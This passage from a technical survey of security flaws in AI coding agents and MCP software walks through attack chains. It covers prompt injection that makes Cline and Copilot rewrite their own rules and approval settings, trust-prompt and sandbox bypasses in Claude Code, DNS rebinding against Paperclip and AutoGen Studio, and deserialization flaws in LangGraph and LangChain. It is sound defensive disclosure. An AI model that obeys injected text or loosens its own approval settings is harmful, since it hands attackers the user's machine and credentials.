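Li and colleagues combined several vectors in a staged attack on Cline, a coding agent that works inside a code editor. The victim maintains an open-source project and uses Cline to sort incoming issues (bug reports and requests that anyone can post). He has allowed the agent to read and edit files, but not to run commands or use MCP tools. He warns it that an issue may contain a prompt injection and tells it to print any such text instead of following it.

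The attacker hides an injection in a debug log in the issue. The model recognizes the injection and prints it, as the maintainer asked. But Cline finds tool calls by looking for certain tags in the model's output. The printed text contains those tags, so Cline runs the quoted call as though the model had issued it.

| Stage | What the attacker controls | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text | Text in the model's context, with the tool role | The current session |
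| Printed text | Two file writes, which use the maintainer's permission to edit | The current session |
| Rules file | Instructions that Cline loads with the system role | Every later session in the project |
| Settings file | Cline's approval policy, with approvals switched off for commands and MCP tools | Every project the maintainer opens in Cline |
| A later issue | Commands on the maintainer's machine | Whatever the maintainer's account can reach |

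The rules file has a name associated with Windsurf, another coding tool, but Cline also reads it. It instructs the agent to approve pull requests from two accounts without scrutiny. Li and colleagues present the final stage as something the attacker could do next. It requires the maintainer to restart Cline without noticing the changed settings.

Cline wrongly treated text that the model was quoting as a request from the model, and wrongly let permission to edit files extend to the file that stores its permissions. A cautious model couldn't prevent either error, because Cline misread a correct answer. The attack worked on Cline version 3.77.0 with both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Cline and other harnesses have since released mitigations.

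GitHub Copilot had a similar weakness in 2025 (CVE-2025-53773). *GitHub Copilot*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, describes how Copilot could write files in the project folder without the user's approval when it ran in the editor Visual Studio Code. One of those files held the project's editor settings, where an experimental setting could switch off every confirmation. An injection in a source file, web page or issue could make Copilot add this setting and then run a command. The setting took effect immediately, so the user did not have to restart anything, unlike in the Cline attack.

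The blog's author reported the flaw on June 29, 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the issue, and fixed it in its August updates. The vulnerability database GCVE lists Visual Studio 2022 as affected from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12. Embrace The Red recommends that a person approve every file change beforehand, because other files in the project folder, including those that define its tasks and MCP servers, can also lead to code being run. If a developer uses several agents, one may be able to loosen another's settings. Ten of the 12 harnesses that Li and colleagues studied could edit their own configuration when running with automatic approval, while Claude Code and Aider still asked the user first.

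### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

A malicious repository can attack an agent without prompt injection if the harness accepts the settings that come with it. Many coding agents therefore ask whether the user trusts a folder before loading its configuration. In tests of five harnesses, Zhu and colleagues found that marking a project as untrusted reduced the attack success rate from 75.3% to 40.3%. Four of the harnesses still completed all their legitimate work, but Gemini CLI would not start. Many attacks may have continued to work because the agent can still read an untrusted project's files as ordinary content.

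The trust prompt protects the user only if the project's settings have no effect until the user answers it, and Claude Code repeatedly failed to meet this condition. OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) describes one case, in which versions before 2.1.53 determined the permission mode, partly from the repository's own settings file, before deciding whether to show the prompt. A repository could select the mode that bypasses permission checks and so prevent the prompt from appearing.

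*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes an earlier failure involving MCP servers. To start a local server, the harness runs a command from a configuration file. Claude Code normally asked before starting servers defined by a project, but the project's settings could approve them in advance. Donenfeld and Vanunu used this to run a command that opened a calculator, which appeared while the trust prompt was still unanswered. They reported the flaw, CVE-2025-59536, on September 3, 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on September 22. They later found that a project could redirect Claude Code's requests to an attacker's server, leaking the user's API key before the user answered the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed that flaw, CVE-2026-21852, in December.

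Some of the settings belonged to other software, such as the version-control program Git. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Nizry found that Claude Code ran a routine Git check before showing the prompt. Git's configuration in the project folder can name a program to run during this check, so an attacker could supply one. Anthropic delayed the check until after the prompt, but Claude Code still ran other Git commands beforehand, and Nizry found a way to make one of them start a program too. Version 2.0.71 fixed this in December 2025, along with a similar flaw in Claude Code's own project settings.

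A later flaw made Claude Code treat one folder as trusted because the user had trusted another. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), Claude Code consulted a Git file that can link a folder to a repository elsewhere, but did not validate the file's contents. A malicious repository could use this file to point to a folder that the user already trusted, skip the trust prompt and run its commands immediately. The attacker had to know or guess that folder's location. Rapid7 lists versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 as affected and 2.1.84 as fixed.

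### Does trusting a repository mean accepting its settings?

Anthropic fixed all these flaws, which bypassed the user's decision or acted before it. *TrustFall* (Sergey, 2026), a report from the security company Adversa AI, describes a repository that defines a malicious MCP server and approves it in its own settings. Once the user accepts the trust prompt, Claude Code starts the server with the user's full privileges. But Anthropic declined to treat this as a vulnerability. According to Sergey, Anthropic holds that a user who trusts a folder consents to all of its configuration, so the boundary is working as designed.

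There is a reasonable case for this position. Anyone can read the settings in the repository before answering, and teams rely on shared settings so that everyone's agent works the same way. A user who trusts a project will often run its code anyway, which already lets its authors run commands on the machine.

But consent means less when people don't know what they are agreeing to. In 2025, Donenfeld and Vanunu accepted an earlier version of the prompt, which mentioned executing files "with your permission", and a command from the project's settings ran immediately, without another prompt. Anthropic acknowledged in an advisory, reproduced by GitLab, that the warning had not properly explained this, and changed the wording. A later version of the prompt warned explicitly about MCP servers and let the user trust the folder without them. Sergey reports that Anthropic removed both the MCP warning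 and this option in version 2.1.

Gemini CLI's prompt lists the project's MCP servers by name, Cursor CLI's warns about them without listing them, and Copilot CLI's, like Claude Code's, doesn't mention them. All four tools start the servers as soon as the user accepts, and accepting is the default. Claude Code shows no prompt when it runs unattended, for example to check pull requests automatically. Sergey recommends that settings inside the project folder should not be able to approve MCP servers.

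More seriously, even a well-informed user can only consent to the files that exist when they answer. The maintainer in the Cline attack might have read every file in the project beforehand and found nothing wrong, because the agent had not yet written the rules file or changed the settings. The pull request that misled Codex likewise added its override file to a project that the owner had good reason to trust. If a trust decision covers a whole folder without recording its contents, it also covers whatever the agent or an outside contributor puts there later.

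NVD's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail* describes a flaw of this kind that Anthropic fixed in Claude Code 2.1.2. The sandbox did not protect the project's main settings file if the file was missing at startup. Malicious code inside the sandbox could create the file and add commands to it, which would run outside the sandbox with the host's privileges the next time the user started Claude Code. The user may have trusted the project folder, but they had not agreed to a settings file added later.

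## How do network and transport assumptions give outsiders an agent's authority?

The attacks on settings files depended on getting text into a file that the harness loads. Many agent platforms also accept requests over a network, and an attacker whose request passes for the owner's may not need to influence the model. Platforms often treat a request as the owner's if it comes from the same machine, carries a valid token, or displays a sender name on an approved list. These shortcuts work in ordinary use, but researchers have found ways around each.

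### Why a request from the same machine may not come from its owner

A web page open in the user's browser can send requests from the user's machine to a program that listens only on localhost (usually 127.0.0.1, a loopback address). Developers of local tools often assume that such a program needs no login because it listens only on localhost.

Browsers limit the danger with the same-origin policy, which normally stops a page from reading replies from other sites. A browser identifies a site by its protocol, host name and port, not by the numerical address behind the name. It looks up that address in the Domain Name System (DNS), where the owner of a name chooses the addresses it points to. In DNS rebinding, an attacker first points a host name to their own server, which delivers a malicious page, and then points the name to 127.0.0.1. The browser still treats the page and the local program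 as one site, so the page can send the program requests and read the replies.

Each of these requests has a Host header containing the name of the site the browser is trying to reach, which is still the attacker's domain name. A local program can block DNS rebinding by rejecting any request with an unfamiliar name in this header.

### Paperclip's local mode

*Breaking the Paperclip* (Layani, 2026), a technical report from Oasis Security, describes a successful attack of this kind. Paperclip is an open-source platform for managing teams of agents, which it groups into "companies". Each agent has an adapter that connects it to the environment where it runs. One type, the process adapter, runs whatever command the agent's configuration contains. This is intended, but it lets anyone who can add and start an agent run commands with the privileges of the Paperclip server.

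In its default mode for local development, Paperclip listened on loopback and treated every request as an administrator's, without requiring a password or token. In Layani's demonstration, the attacker's host name pointed to both the attacker's server and 127.0.0.1. The developer's browser loaded a page from the server. When the server stopped responding, the browser tried the other address and reached Paperclip. The page then imported a company containing an agent with a command the attacker chose, and started the agent. The command ran with the developer's privileges, and the developer only had to open the page.

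The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.6. According to The Hacker News' *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Attackers Run Host Commands via Malicious Agent Imports* (2026), the demonstration used Firefox on macOS, so it may not work in every browser. Paperclip now checks the host name before assigning an identity to a request. The official advisory lists no patched version, but The Hacker News found the check in the source code of version 2026.416.0, also labeled 0.3.1. Field Effect's *Technical details disclosed for a max-severity Paperclip vulnerability* (2026) dates that version to April 16, almost four months before Oasis published the details.

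### From a new account to a command on the server

Paperclip also has an authenticated mode, in which users sign in over a network. Layani found a separate route to the process adapter in this mode (CVE-2026-41679), with the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. It worked on any server the attacker could reach that still had the default registration settings.

| Step | What Paperclip required | What the attacker gained |
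|---|---|---|
| Register | No invitation and no verified e-mail address | An ordinary account |
| Request a key for the command-line program and approve it | Approval from a signed-in user, who could be the person asking | A lasting key with "board-level" access |
| Import a new company | Board-level access | A company containing an agent with the attacker's command |
| Start the agent | Membership of that company, which the import had granted | A command running with the server's privileges |

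Creating a company directly required administrator rights, but creating one through an import did not. Layani attributes this mismatch to treating an import as a data transfer when it could also install something executable. Paperclip fixed the flaw in version 2026.416.0 by requiring administrator rights to import a new company, and access to an existing company to import into it. The fix blocks the attack at the import step, but open registration is still available.

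All these steps take place inside one product, so a single advisory covers the chain and its score reflects the final damage.

A third flaw, with a score of 8.3, affected several routes (server addresses that each handle one kind of request). Paperclip relied on each route to reject requests without a login, but some routes didn't do so. A stranger could read the agents' instructions and details of the server's setup. Anyone who knew the identifier of an agent's run could also retrieve the tasks associated with it, even tasks belonging to another company. Version 2026.416.0 added the missing checks.

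### Did anyone exploit the Paperclip flaws?

There is little evidence of real attacks, and it concerns only the registration route. SC Media wrote that the bug "let an attacker exploit flaws" in Paperclip, but its article covers the researchers' findings and mentions no victims. The Hacker News found no authoritative report of exploitation as of August 5, 2026, and the flaw was not in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. However, in June the security company Rapid7 had published a module that automates the whole attack, so exploiting the flaw no longer took much skill.

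However, GCVE's *Paperclip Vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Import Authorization Bypass* (2026) includes a later entry, dated August 17, in which the European Union's network of incident-response teams marks the flaw as exploited. The entry gives the status as confirmed but the confidence as 75%, lists the type of exploitation as unknown and gives no details of any incident. It seems reasonable to believe that someone has used the flaw, but there is no public basis for estimating how often or with what results.

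### When the agent opens the page

DNS rebinding requires a person to visit a malicious website, but an agent that browses the web may visit one on its own, as Microsoft (2026) showed with the AutoJack attack. AutoJack targeted AutoGen Studio, which is an interface for prototyping agent systems and can start local MCP servers. The attack needs a browsing agent on the same machine as AutoGen Studio and a way to get that agent to open the attacker's page, such as a link or a prompt injection.

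AutoJack combined three weaknesses. To exclude outside websites, AutoGen Studio accepted connections to its MCP service only if the Origin header named localhost. Its login system skipped the MCP service because the developers expected the service to do its own checks. The service never did, so turning on logins made no difference. Finally, the service took the command for starting an MCP server from the request and would run any program. In Microsoft's demonstration, an agent that summarizes web pages opened a malicious page, which launched a calculator on the developer's desktop.

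Microsoft writes that whatever an agent loads "inherits the localhost identity", but does not explain how this changes the Origin header. A browser normally takes that header from the address of the page, regardless of which machine the browser runs on, so an agent's browser should fail the Origin check just as a person's would. The check is a poor defence against agents in any case, because an agent that can run its own code can set the header to any value.

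The maintainers fixed the flaw in AutoGen's source code. The MCP service now goes through the normal login system and no longer accepts commands from the request URL. Microsoft said the vulnerable code never appeared on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, but The Hacker News (2026) found it there in two pre-release versions, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, which a standard installation would not select. In June, PyPI still had no fixed version for people who had installed them. Neither Microsoft nor The Hacker News reported any real attacks.

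A local service that can run commands therefore must require its own login, even if it listens only on loopback. Microsoft also recommends running the browsing agent under a different account from the developer's, or in a separate container or virtual machine.

### A valid token in the wrong hands

Many access tokens work for anyone who holds a copy, so a valid token does not necessarily show who is using it or why. A token can leak, as one did in OpenClaw, or the system can issue it to someone who should not have it, as Paperclip did. Layani points out that agents make this worse, because after a request passes through several agents and tools, the final system may receive only a valid token, with no record of the user or the task.

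An outsider can gain access through an MCP proxy without stealing a token from its owner. The proxy is an MCP server that connects agents to another company's service, such as online file storage. It typically uses OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program access to an account without revealing their password. The service asks the user for consent, then sends a short-lived code to the program's return address, and the program exchanges the code for a token.

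The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes how this can go wrong. The proxy has registered with the storage service under one client identity, which it uses for everyone, while any MCP client can register itself with the proxy. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. A user connects an honest client and approves the proxy on the storage service's consent page. The service saves a cookie in the browser so that it need not ask again.
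2. An attacker registers a client with the proxy and gives a return address that the attacker controls.
3. The user clicks on the attacker's link, which starts a new login. The storage service recognizes the proxy's identity and the cookie, and skips the consent page.
4. The proxy completes the login and sends a code of its own to the attacker's return address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can then use the storage service, through the proxy, as that user.

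The proxy is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it uses access that the user granted for one client to act for another. The storage service has a record that the user approved the proxy, but it cannot tell the clients behind the proxy apart. To prevent this, the proxy should get the user's consent for each client before it contacts the service, and send codes only to the exact return address that the client registered. The developers of each proxy have to build in the consent step, so no single patch can fix the problem.

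### A server that attacks the client

The login process can also expose the user's machine. Some agent applications could start local MCP servers but not connect to remote ones, so developers relayed messages through a small program called mcp-remote. When a remote server requires a login, it supplies the address of its login page, and mcp-remote passes that address to the operating system to open in a browser.

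In July 2025, the security company JFrog disclosed that mcp-remote did not properly check this address (CVE-2025-6514, CVSS score 9.6). A malicious server could supply a crafted address that made the operating system run a command. On Windows, the attacker could choose the whole command, while on macOS and Linux, JFrog showed that the attacker could start programs but had less control over their arguments. The attack required the user to connect to a malicious server or to use an unencrypted connection that an attacker could alter. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 were vulnerable, and version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw.

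The error was to trust login details from a server before establishing that the server was trustworthy. The attack happened before the user had logged in or the model had called any tool, so an approval policy for tool calls could not have prevented it.

### Names that anyone can change

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can control through chat applications, uses access lists to decide whose messages to obey. Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 security advisories describing cases where these lists identified senders by names that users could change. The affected platforms included Telegram, Discord, Google Chat, Matrix and iMessage.

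On Nextcloud Talk, for example, every user has a permanent identifier and a display name, and OpenClaw accepted either when checking its list of allowed users. If the owner had listed "alice", anyone on the same platform could change their display name to "alice" and give the agent instructions. On Telegram, people can give up their usernames and others can then claim them, so an owner who had listed a friend's username might later let in a stranger. In both cases, the impostor needed no prompt injection, because the agent was supposed to follow instructions from people on the list.

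The developers knew about name matching and had written tests to confirm that it worked. After the Telegram fix, the same test confirmed that OpenClaw rejects usernames. The fixes for both platforms removed name matching, leaving only permanent identifiers. For Telegram, the developers also supplied a repair tool that replaces each listed username with the numeric identifier of whoever currently holds it. If a username had already changed hands, the repair would presumably give the new holder lasting access.

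Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the repetition to OpenClaw's structure, in which the developer of each chat platform's adapter decided separately how to identify senders. They argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13 flaws. The same structure contributed to ten advisories about OpenClaw accepting incoming messages without verifying the platform's cryptographic signature. Some of those adapters skipped the check for messages arriving through loopback or a proxy, which in practice disabled it.

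The 13 advisories come from an analysis of 35 advisories about chat platforms. By mid-April 2026 this category contained 119, but Suwansathit and colleagues do not break down the larger number in the same way.

### What a scan of public MCP servers found

These cases show how access checks fail, but not how many servers have adequate checks. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) looked for MCP servers on the public internet in four scans between July 15 and 24, 2026. Candidate addresses came from eleven sources, including public logs of website certificates, software registries, directories of MCP servers and search engines for internet-connected devices. Padilla's software sent each candidate an opening MCP message and counted it as a server if the reply was valid. This confirmed 640 servers, 414 of which went through the full set of security tests.

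Padilla reports an authentication weakness in 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%). This figure counts every server without OAuth, including those that required an API key or a fixed token, though many of the fixed tokens were predictable or empty. In the third scan, which recorded separately whether a server required any credential, 106 of 464 confirmed servers (about 23%) offered tools without one. Padilla also left out servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error, so the sample leans towards open ones. Some servers may be open on purpose, for example to let anyone search public documents.

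Padilla attributes the missing logins to MCP's history. Its designers first planned for servers that an application starts on the user's machine, where the operating system controls access. Developers later put servers on the internet, but the standard tools did not require them to add a login.

The tests also led to 68 reportable vulnerabilities, which Padilla checked by hand and submitted as security advisories. Nineteen were public at the time of writing, and the rest were under a 90-day embargo. One server had a tool that could fetch any web address, including the address of the cloud provider's metadata service, which can issue credentials to the machine. A request to that address took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a comparison request. Padilla concludes that the credentials were accessible but did not retrieve any, and a slow reply alone does not prove that they were accessible.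 The maintainer has since restricted the tool to approved sites.

Across the 640 servers, 687 tools appeared to run shell commands without requiring a login. Padilla identified them largely from their names and descriptions and sent only harmless test commands, so the number reflects what servers advertised more than what an attacker could do. One server can also offer many such tools.

Criminals look for exposed AI services. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) describes a campaign that has used infected machines to mine cryptocurrency since April 2026. Most victims seem to have been running vulnerable versions of open-source AI software, such as LiteLLM, which connects applications to language models. One sample of the malware targeted a LiteLLM feature that tests MCP connections and has a known command-injection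 flaw (CVE-2026-42271).

A scan of the internet cannot measure the security of private deployments because it does not reach MCP servers that run as local processes, which Padilla thinks may be the majority, or those inside a company's network. Padilla's method would also have missed Paperclip in local mode and AutoGen Studio on a developer's laptop, because both listen only on loopback. Private servers might be safer because fewer people can connect to them, or less safe because their developers rely on the network to keep strangers out. Even for public servers, the results go out of date quickly, since 193 of the 464 servers in the third scan had disappeared three days later.

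## How do tool schemas and saved state turn data into commands?

A request that gets past the network and login checks still has to be in the right form. A tool's schema sets the form of a call to that tool, and a serialization format sets the form of saved state. Harmful data can also be well formed, though developers sometimes rely on these formats to keep it out.

### What a schema checks

Suppose a company's support agent has a tool called send_report, which e-mails a customer's account report. Its schema requires three arguments.

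| Argument | What the schema requires | A value it rejects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| customer_id | A whole number above zero | "twelve" | Whether the person asking may see this customer's report |
| format | "pdf" or "csv" | "exe" | Whether this customer's data may leave the company as a spreadsheet |
| recipient | Text in the form of an e-mail address | "the usual place" | Whether this address may receive the report |

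An attacker's message to the support desk contains a hidden instruction to send customer 4071's report to an outside address. If the model follows the instruction, its tool call passes every check because it contains a whole number, a permitted format and a valid address.

Restricting the recipient to addresses at the company's own domain would stop this attack, but it would also stop the agent from sending reports to customers. Whether an address is acceptable depends on who is asking, and the schema gives the server no reliable way to identify them. Adding a "requested_by" argument would not help, because the model would fill it in from the same context that contains the attacker's text. The server has to get the caller's identity from a login and then look up what that caller is allowed to do.

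A tool's definition also shows the model that the tool exists. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) compares a server's declared list of tools to a whitelist and counts it, along with the message format rules, among MCP's built-in safeguards. The paper calls these safeguards limited because they mainly provide basic validation and traceability.

Few tool definitions mention security. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers the definitions of 1,856 tools from 100 popular MCP servers. Every tool had an input schema, but only 7% of the tool descriptions and under 2% of the parameter descriptions included security guidance.

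### A function offered to the model by mistake

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. One of its plugins runs Python code in a cloud sandbox with its own file system, and helper functions on the host move files in and out. Microsoft (2026) found that in the .NET version, the download helper had accidentally been marked as a function the model could call (CVE-2026-25592). The model could therefore choose where on the host to save a file, and nothing checked the location.

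An attacker with a working prompt injection could make the agent write a malicious script inside the sandbox, where it was harmless to the host. A second instruction could make the agent download the script to the host's Windows Startup folder, so that it would run the next time a user signed in. Both calls matched their schemas, and the second was possible only because the model's list of tools included a function meant for the developers' own code.

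In version 1.71.0 of the .NET kit, Microsoft removed the label, which is enough to break the chain, and added a check that limits downloads to permitted folders when a developer's code calls the function directly. GCVE's *Semantic Kernel has Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's advisory, also lists the Python package as affected before version 1.39.3. This may be because the upload helper accepted any path on the host in both the .NET and Python versions, so an injection could copy private files into the sandbox. Developers who cannot upgrade can add a filter that checks the path in each call against a list of permitted paths.

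### A city name that contains code

In another Semantic Kernel flaw (CVE-2026-26030), the model called a function it was supposed to call. Microsoft's demonstration agent finds hotels with a search tool that takes a city name. By default, the framework's in-memory store inserted that name, in quotation marks, into a line of Python code and ran the line to select matching hotels. A city name that closed the quotation marks early could therefore add code to that line.

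The framework's developers had foreseen this danger, so the software scanned each line for forbidden names before running it. Microsoft's researchers got around the scan by using names not on the list, and opened a calculator on the host with a single prompt. The attack required a prompt injection and an agent that used this search plugin with the in-memory store in its default configuration. Version 1.39.4 of the Python package fixed the flaw, mainly by allowing only approved expression types and functions.

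The schema correctly described a city name as text. A stricter schema could have banned apostrophes, but then users could not have searched for hotels in L'Aquila. It is more reliable to compare the name with the stored records as a value, without making it part of a program.

Attackers look for gaps between a schema and the code behind it, but such gaps also cause ordinary bugs. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) has a category for values that satisfy the declared schema but violate the assumptions of the code that receives them, such as an empty value that the schema permits but the code cannot handle.

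Shi and colleagues describe an example in Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages to a simple text format. Its schema required a web address as text, and the server fetched any address it received, including pages on its own private network (CVE-2025-5276). A contributor later restricted the tool to addresses outside private ranges. A user then pointed out that attackers could still bypass the check, so Shi and colleagues call the restriction a mitigation rather than a fix.

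### Servers that accept malformed requests

A schema offers even less protection if the software does not enforce it. Most developers of MCP servers rely on the official development kits to check incoming messages. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 version of the protocol with the Python and TypeScript kits.

For rules about the form of messages, their software looked for a matching check in each kit, then tested whether the kit accepted a value that broke the rule. One field, for example, must contain a number between 0 and 1, but the Python kit accepted 1001. For rules about behaviour, a language model read the relevant code and suggested possible omissions, which were then reviewed and tested. Only 5 of the model's 39 suggestions were confirmed, compared with 27 of the 44 that came from direct comparison.

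This left 32 confirmed gaps, 13 in the Python kit and 19 in the TypeScript kit. Nineteen of the 32 involved web-style addresses or templates for them, which the kits accepted without checking the syntax. Both kits had passed all 42 applicable checks in the protocol's official test suite, largely because the suite sends well-formed messages and confirms that the software handles them correctly.

Sun and colleagues then sent malformed values to 32 public servers from companies including Adobe, Google and Microsoft. All 32 accepted an invalid address in two fields of the opening exchange. But of the 21 servers that supported requests for resources, such as stored documents, 15 rejected a malformed request, five searched for the resource and reported that it did not exist, and one accepted the request.

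None of these findings amounts to a break-in. An invalid address in a description of the client does no harm unless a later program displays or opens it. But a developer using the kit may assume it has checked the address and not check it themselves. The kits' developers reproduced the findings, and Sun and colleagues are withholding the details until fixes are available.

### Which flaws dominate in MCP software?

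Two studies have counted published flaws in MCP software. Shi and colleagues searched the US National Vulnerability Database for "MCP" in February 2026 and found 116 entries, 35 of them about open-source MCP servers. They found another 18 flaws in the issue trackers of the 100 popular servers in their sample, for a total of 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers.

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) started from 119 public records, also up to February 2026, that matched the same term or the protocol's full name. It excluded duplicates, incomplete records and those in which "MCP" meant something else, such as a part of the Linux kernel, which left 24 flaws: 11 in servers, 8 in clients and 5 in development kits.

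| Type of flaw | Shi and colleagues (53) | He and colleagues (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 27 | 7 |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 9 | 5 |
| Unauthorized access | 6 | 2 |
| DNS rebinding | 4 | 2 |
| Code injection or remote code execution | 2 | 4 |
| Other | 5 | 4 |

Command injection is the most common type in both samples. He et al. attribute 18 of their 24 cases at least partly to poor input validation, and Shi et al. classify 43 of their 53 as cases where untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation. In 40 of the 53, the flaw takes effect during a tool call, after the point where the schema could have rejected the arguments.

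The two studies do not independently confirm each other, because they drew on largely the same public records. They also filtered those records very differently. Shi and colleagues kept 35 server flaws, while He and colleagues kept 11 from a search of about the same size and date. The proportions are therefore rough, and they describe only published flaws, which may differ from the rest.

The average fix in Shi and colleagues' sample changed about 204 lines of code and arrived 37 days after disclosure, and 4 of the 41 repaired flaws were still exploitable. As an alternative to repairing the code, Shi and colleagues added security warnings to the tool descriptions that the model reads. In tests on GPT-4o with 792 malicious prompts, the warnings reduced the attack success rate from 56.6% to 6.7%, and also requiring the model to review its calls reduced it to 0.04%. A warning about the wrong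 type of flaw still reduced the rate to 9.9%, so much of the benefit may come from making the model more cautious in general. The tests did not measure how often a more cautious model refuses legitimate calls. The warnings also don't stop an attacker who can send requests directly to the server, because the vulnerable code is still there.

### How loading saved data can run code

Unsafe deserialization was among the most common errors in Shifat and colleagues' wider sample of language-model software, but neither MCP sample has a category for it. The error affects programs that save and reload their state, as many agent frameworks do.

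Every object that a program saves belongs to a class, a piece of code that defines what the object contains and can do. Simple storage formats can hold numbers, text and lists, but not dates or objects from classes the developer wrote. One solution is to store instructions for rebuilding the object. For a date, these might be the name of the code library that contains the date class, the name of the class, and the value to give it.

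To load the date, the program opens the named library, finds the named class and calls it with the stored value. Calling a class runs its code, which is harmless for a date. But the same procedure works for any function in any library the program can open, including functions that run operating-system commands. An attacker who can write the three items can therefore choose which function the program calls, and with what value, when it loads the data.

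A format check would not detect the attack, because the data contains the three correctly encoded items the loader expects. The program needs a list of the classes it may rebuild, or good reason to believe that nobody else could have written the data.

### The LangGraph chain

LangGraph is an open-source framework, from the makers of LangChain, for agents that keep state across many steps. It has more than 50 million downloads a month. Its checkpointer saves the agent's state after each step so that the agent can resume its work or look up an earlier stage. In *From SQLi to RCE* (2026), Porat, a researcher at the security company Check Point, describes how two flaws in this system let an outsider run code on the server.

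An application can retrieve an agent's past checkpoints from LangGraph and filter them, for example to those where the field "user_id" has the value "alice". LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer, which stores checkpoints in a small local database, turned this filter into an SQL query. It passed the value separately from the query, which is the standard defence against SQL injection, but pasted the field name directly into the query's text (CVE-2025-67644). An attacker who could choose the field name could therefore rewrite the query.

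The attacker could use this to add an invented row to the results. The row existed only in the database's reply, but LangGraph treated it as a saved checkpoint and decoded its contents. Its decoder for MessagePack, a compact binary format, rebuilt objects by the three-item method and let the data name any function (CVE-2026-28277). Decoding the invented checkpoint ran the attacker's command with the server's privileges. According to Check Point, such a server typically holds the agent's API keys, its conversation history and its credentials for other systems.

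Porat also reported a similar query flaw in a checkpointer for Redis, another kind of database.

| Flaw | What the attacker must control | What the attacker gains | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644 | Field names in a filter, with the SQLite checkpointer | Control over the rows that the query returns | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 (December 2025) |
| CVE-2026-28277 | The bytes of a checkpoint that the application loads | Code running on the server | langgraph 1.0.10 (March 2026), with strict mode switched on |
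| CVE-2026-27022 | Field names or values in a filter, with the Redis checkpointer | Checkpoints that the filter should have excluded | langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 (February 2026) |

The chain affects teams that self-host LangGraph with a vulnerable checkpointer and let their application's users choose the filter for the checkpoint history. Check Point notes that self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in login, so an exposed application may be open to anyone unless its developers add one. LangChain's managed service, LangSmith Deployment, uses a different database, PostgreSQL, and is not vulnerable.

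Check Point lists Redis deployments among those exposed to the chain, but Porat demonstrates code execution only through SQLite. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27022* (2026) places the Redis flaw in a JavaScript package, while the decoding flaw is in LangGraph's Python package. OSV's *RediSearch Query Injection in @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis* (2026) gives the Redis flaw a severity score of 6.5, which reflects only a loss of confidentiality.

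### Two advisories that each assumed the other half was missing

LangChain's advisories for the two flaws in the chain show how scoring flaws separately can understate a combined attack. LangChain rated the decoding flaw as moderate in an advisory reproduced in GCVE's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026). It reasoned that an attacker would first need privileged write access to the checkpoint database, which would already be a serious incident, and it knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments. But the query flaw let an attacker supply a checkpoint without writing to the database.

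The query flaw scored 7.3, mostly for exposing data. In the advisory, reproduced in OSV's *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (2025), LangChain suggested that users who could choose field names would probably have legitimate access to the database anyway. If so, reading more of it might not count as privilege escalation, but running code on the server would, because permission to search a database does not normally include that.

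LangChain had a reasonable basis for its view of the decoding flaw when it published that advisory in March 2026. Porat had reported both flaws the previous November, and LangChain had fixed the query three weeks later, which closed the known route, but only for users who had updated the SQLite package. MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) includes a March assessment in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation.

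The decoder fix in LangGraph 1.0.10 can restrict decoding to a list of safe types and those the application declares, but only if the developer turns on strict mode. By default, the decoder still rebuilds unlisted types and logs a warning. An attacker who found another way to alter a checkpoint, perhaps with a stolen database password, might therefore still be able to run code on an updated server.

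### When a framework saves an attacker's data as its own

The LangGraph attacker had to get a false checkpoint into the results of a query. In an earlier flaw in LangChain itself (CVE-2025-68664), the attacker could skip this step because the framework saved untrusted data in a form that it later trusted.

When LangChain saves one of its own objects, it marks the data with a reserved key, "lc". Ordinary data can contain the same key, and the saving function failed to escape it to show that it was only data, so LangChain treated it as a genuine LangChain object when loading it. Cline made a similar mistake when the model quoted a tool call and Cline treated it as a real one.

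The most common attack route was through extra fields in the model's response, according to Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs*, which reproduces the advisory. A prompt injection could influence those fields, and some of LangChain's streaming functions saved and reloaded them automatically, so an attacker did not need access to the saved data. Porat, who also found this flaw while at the security company Cyata, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that it was interesting because it lay in how data was saved, not how it was loaded. Developers were vulnerable even if they loaded only data that their own application had saved.

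The injected object could make LangChain copy a secret, such as an API key, from the server's environment into the loaded data. It could also make LangChain create objects from a limited set of trusted packages, some of which contact other machines or handle files when created. The attacker could not name any function they chose, as they could in LangGraph, so this flaw is a less direct route to running commands. However, the next step of an attack chain might require a stolen key.

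NVD's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) lists versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 as fixed. LangChain now escapes the reserved key when it saves data. It also limits which objects it will rebuild, no longer reads secrets from the environment by default, and blocks a type of template that can run code.

### Why correct form does not establish authority

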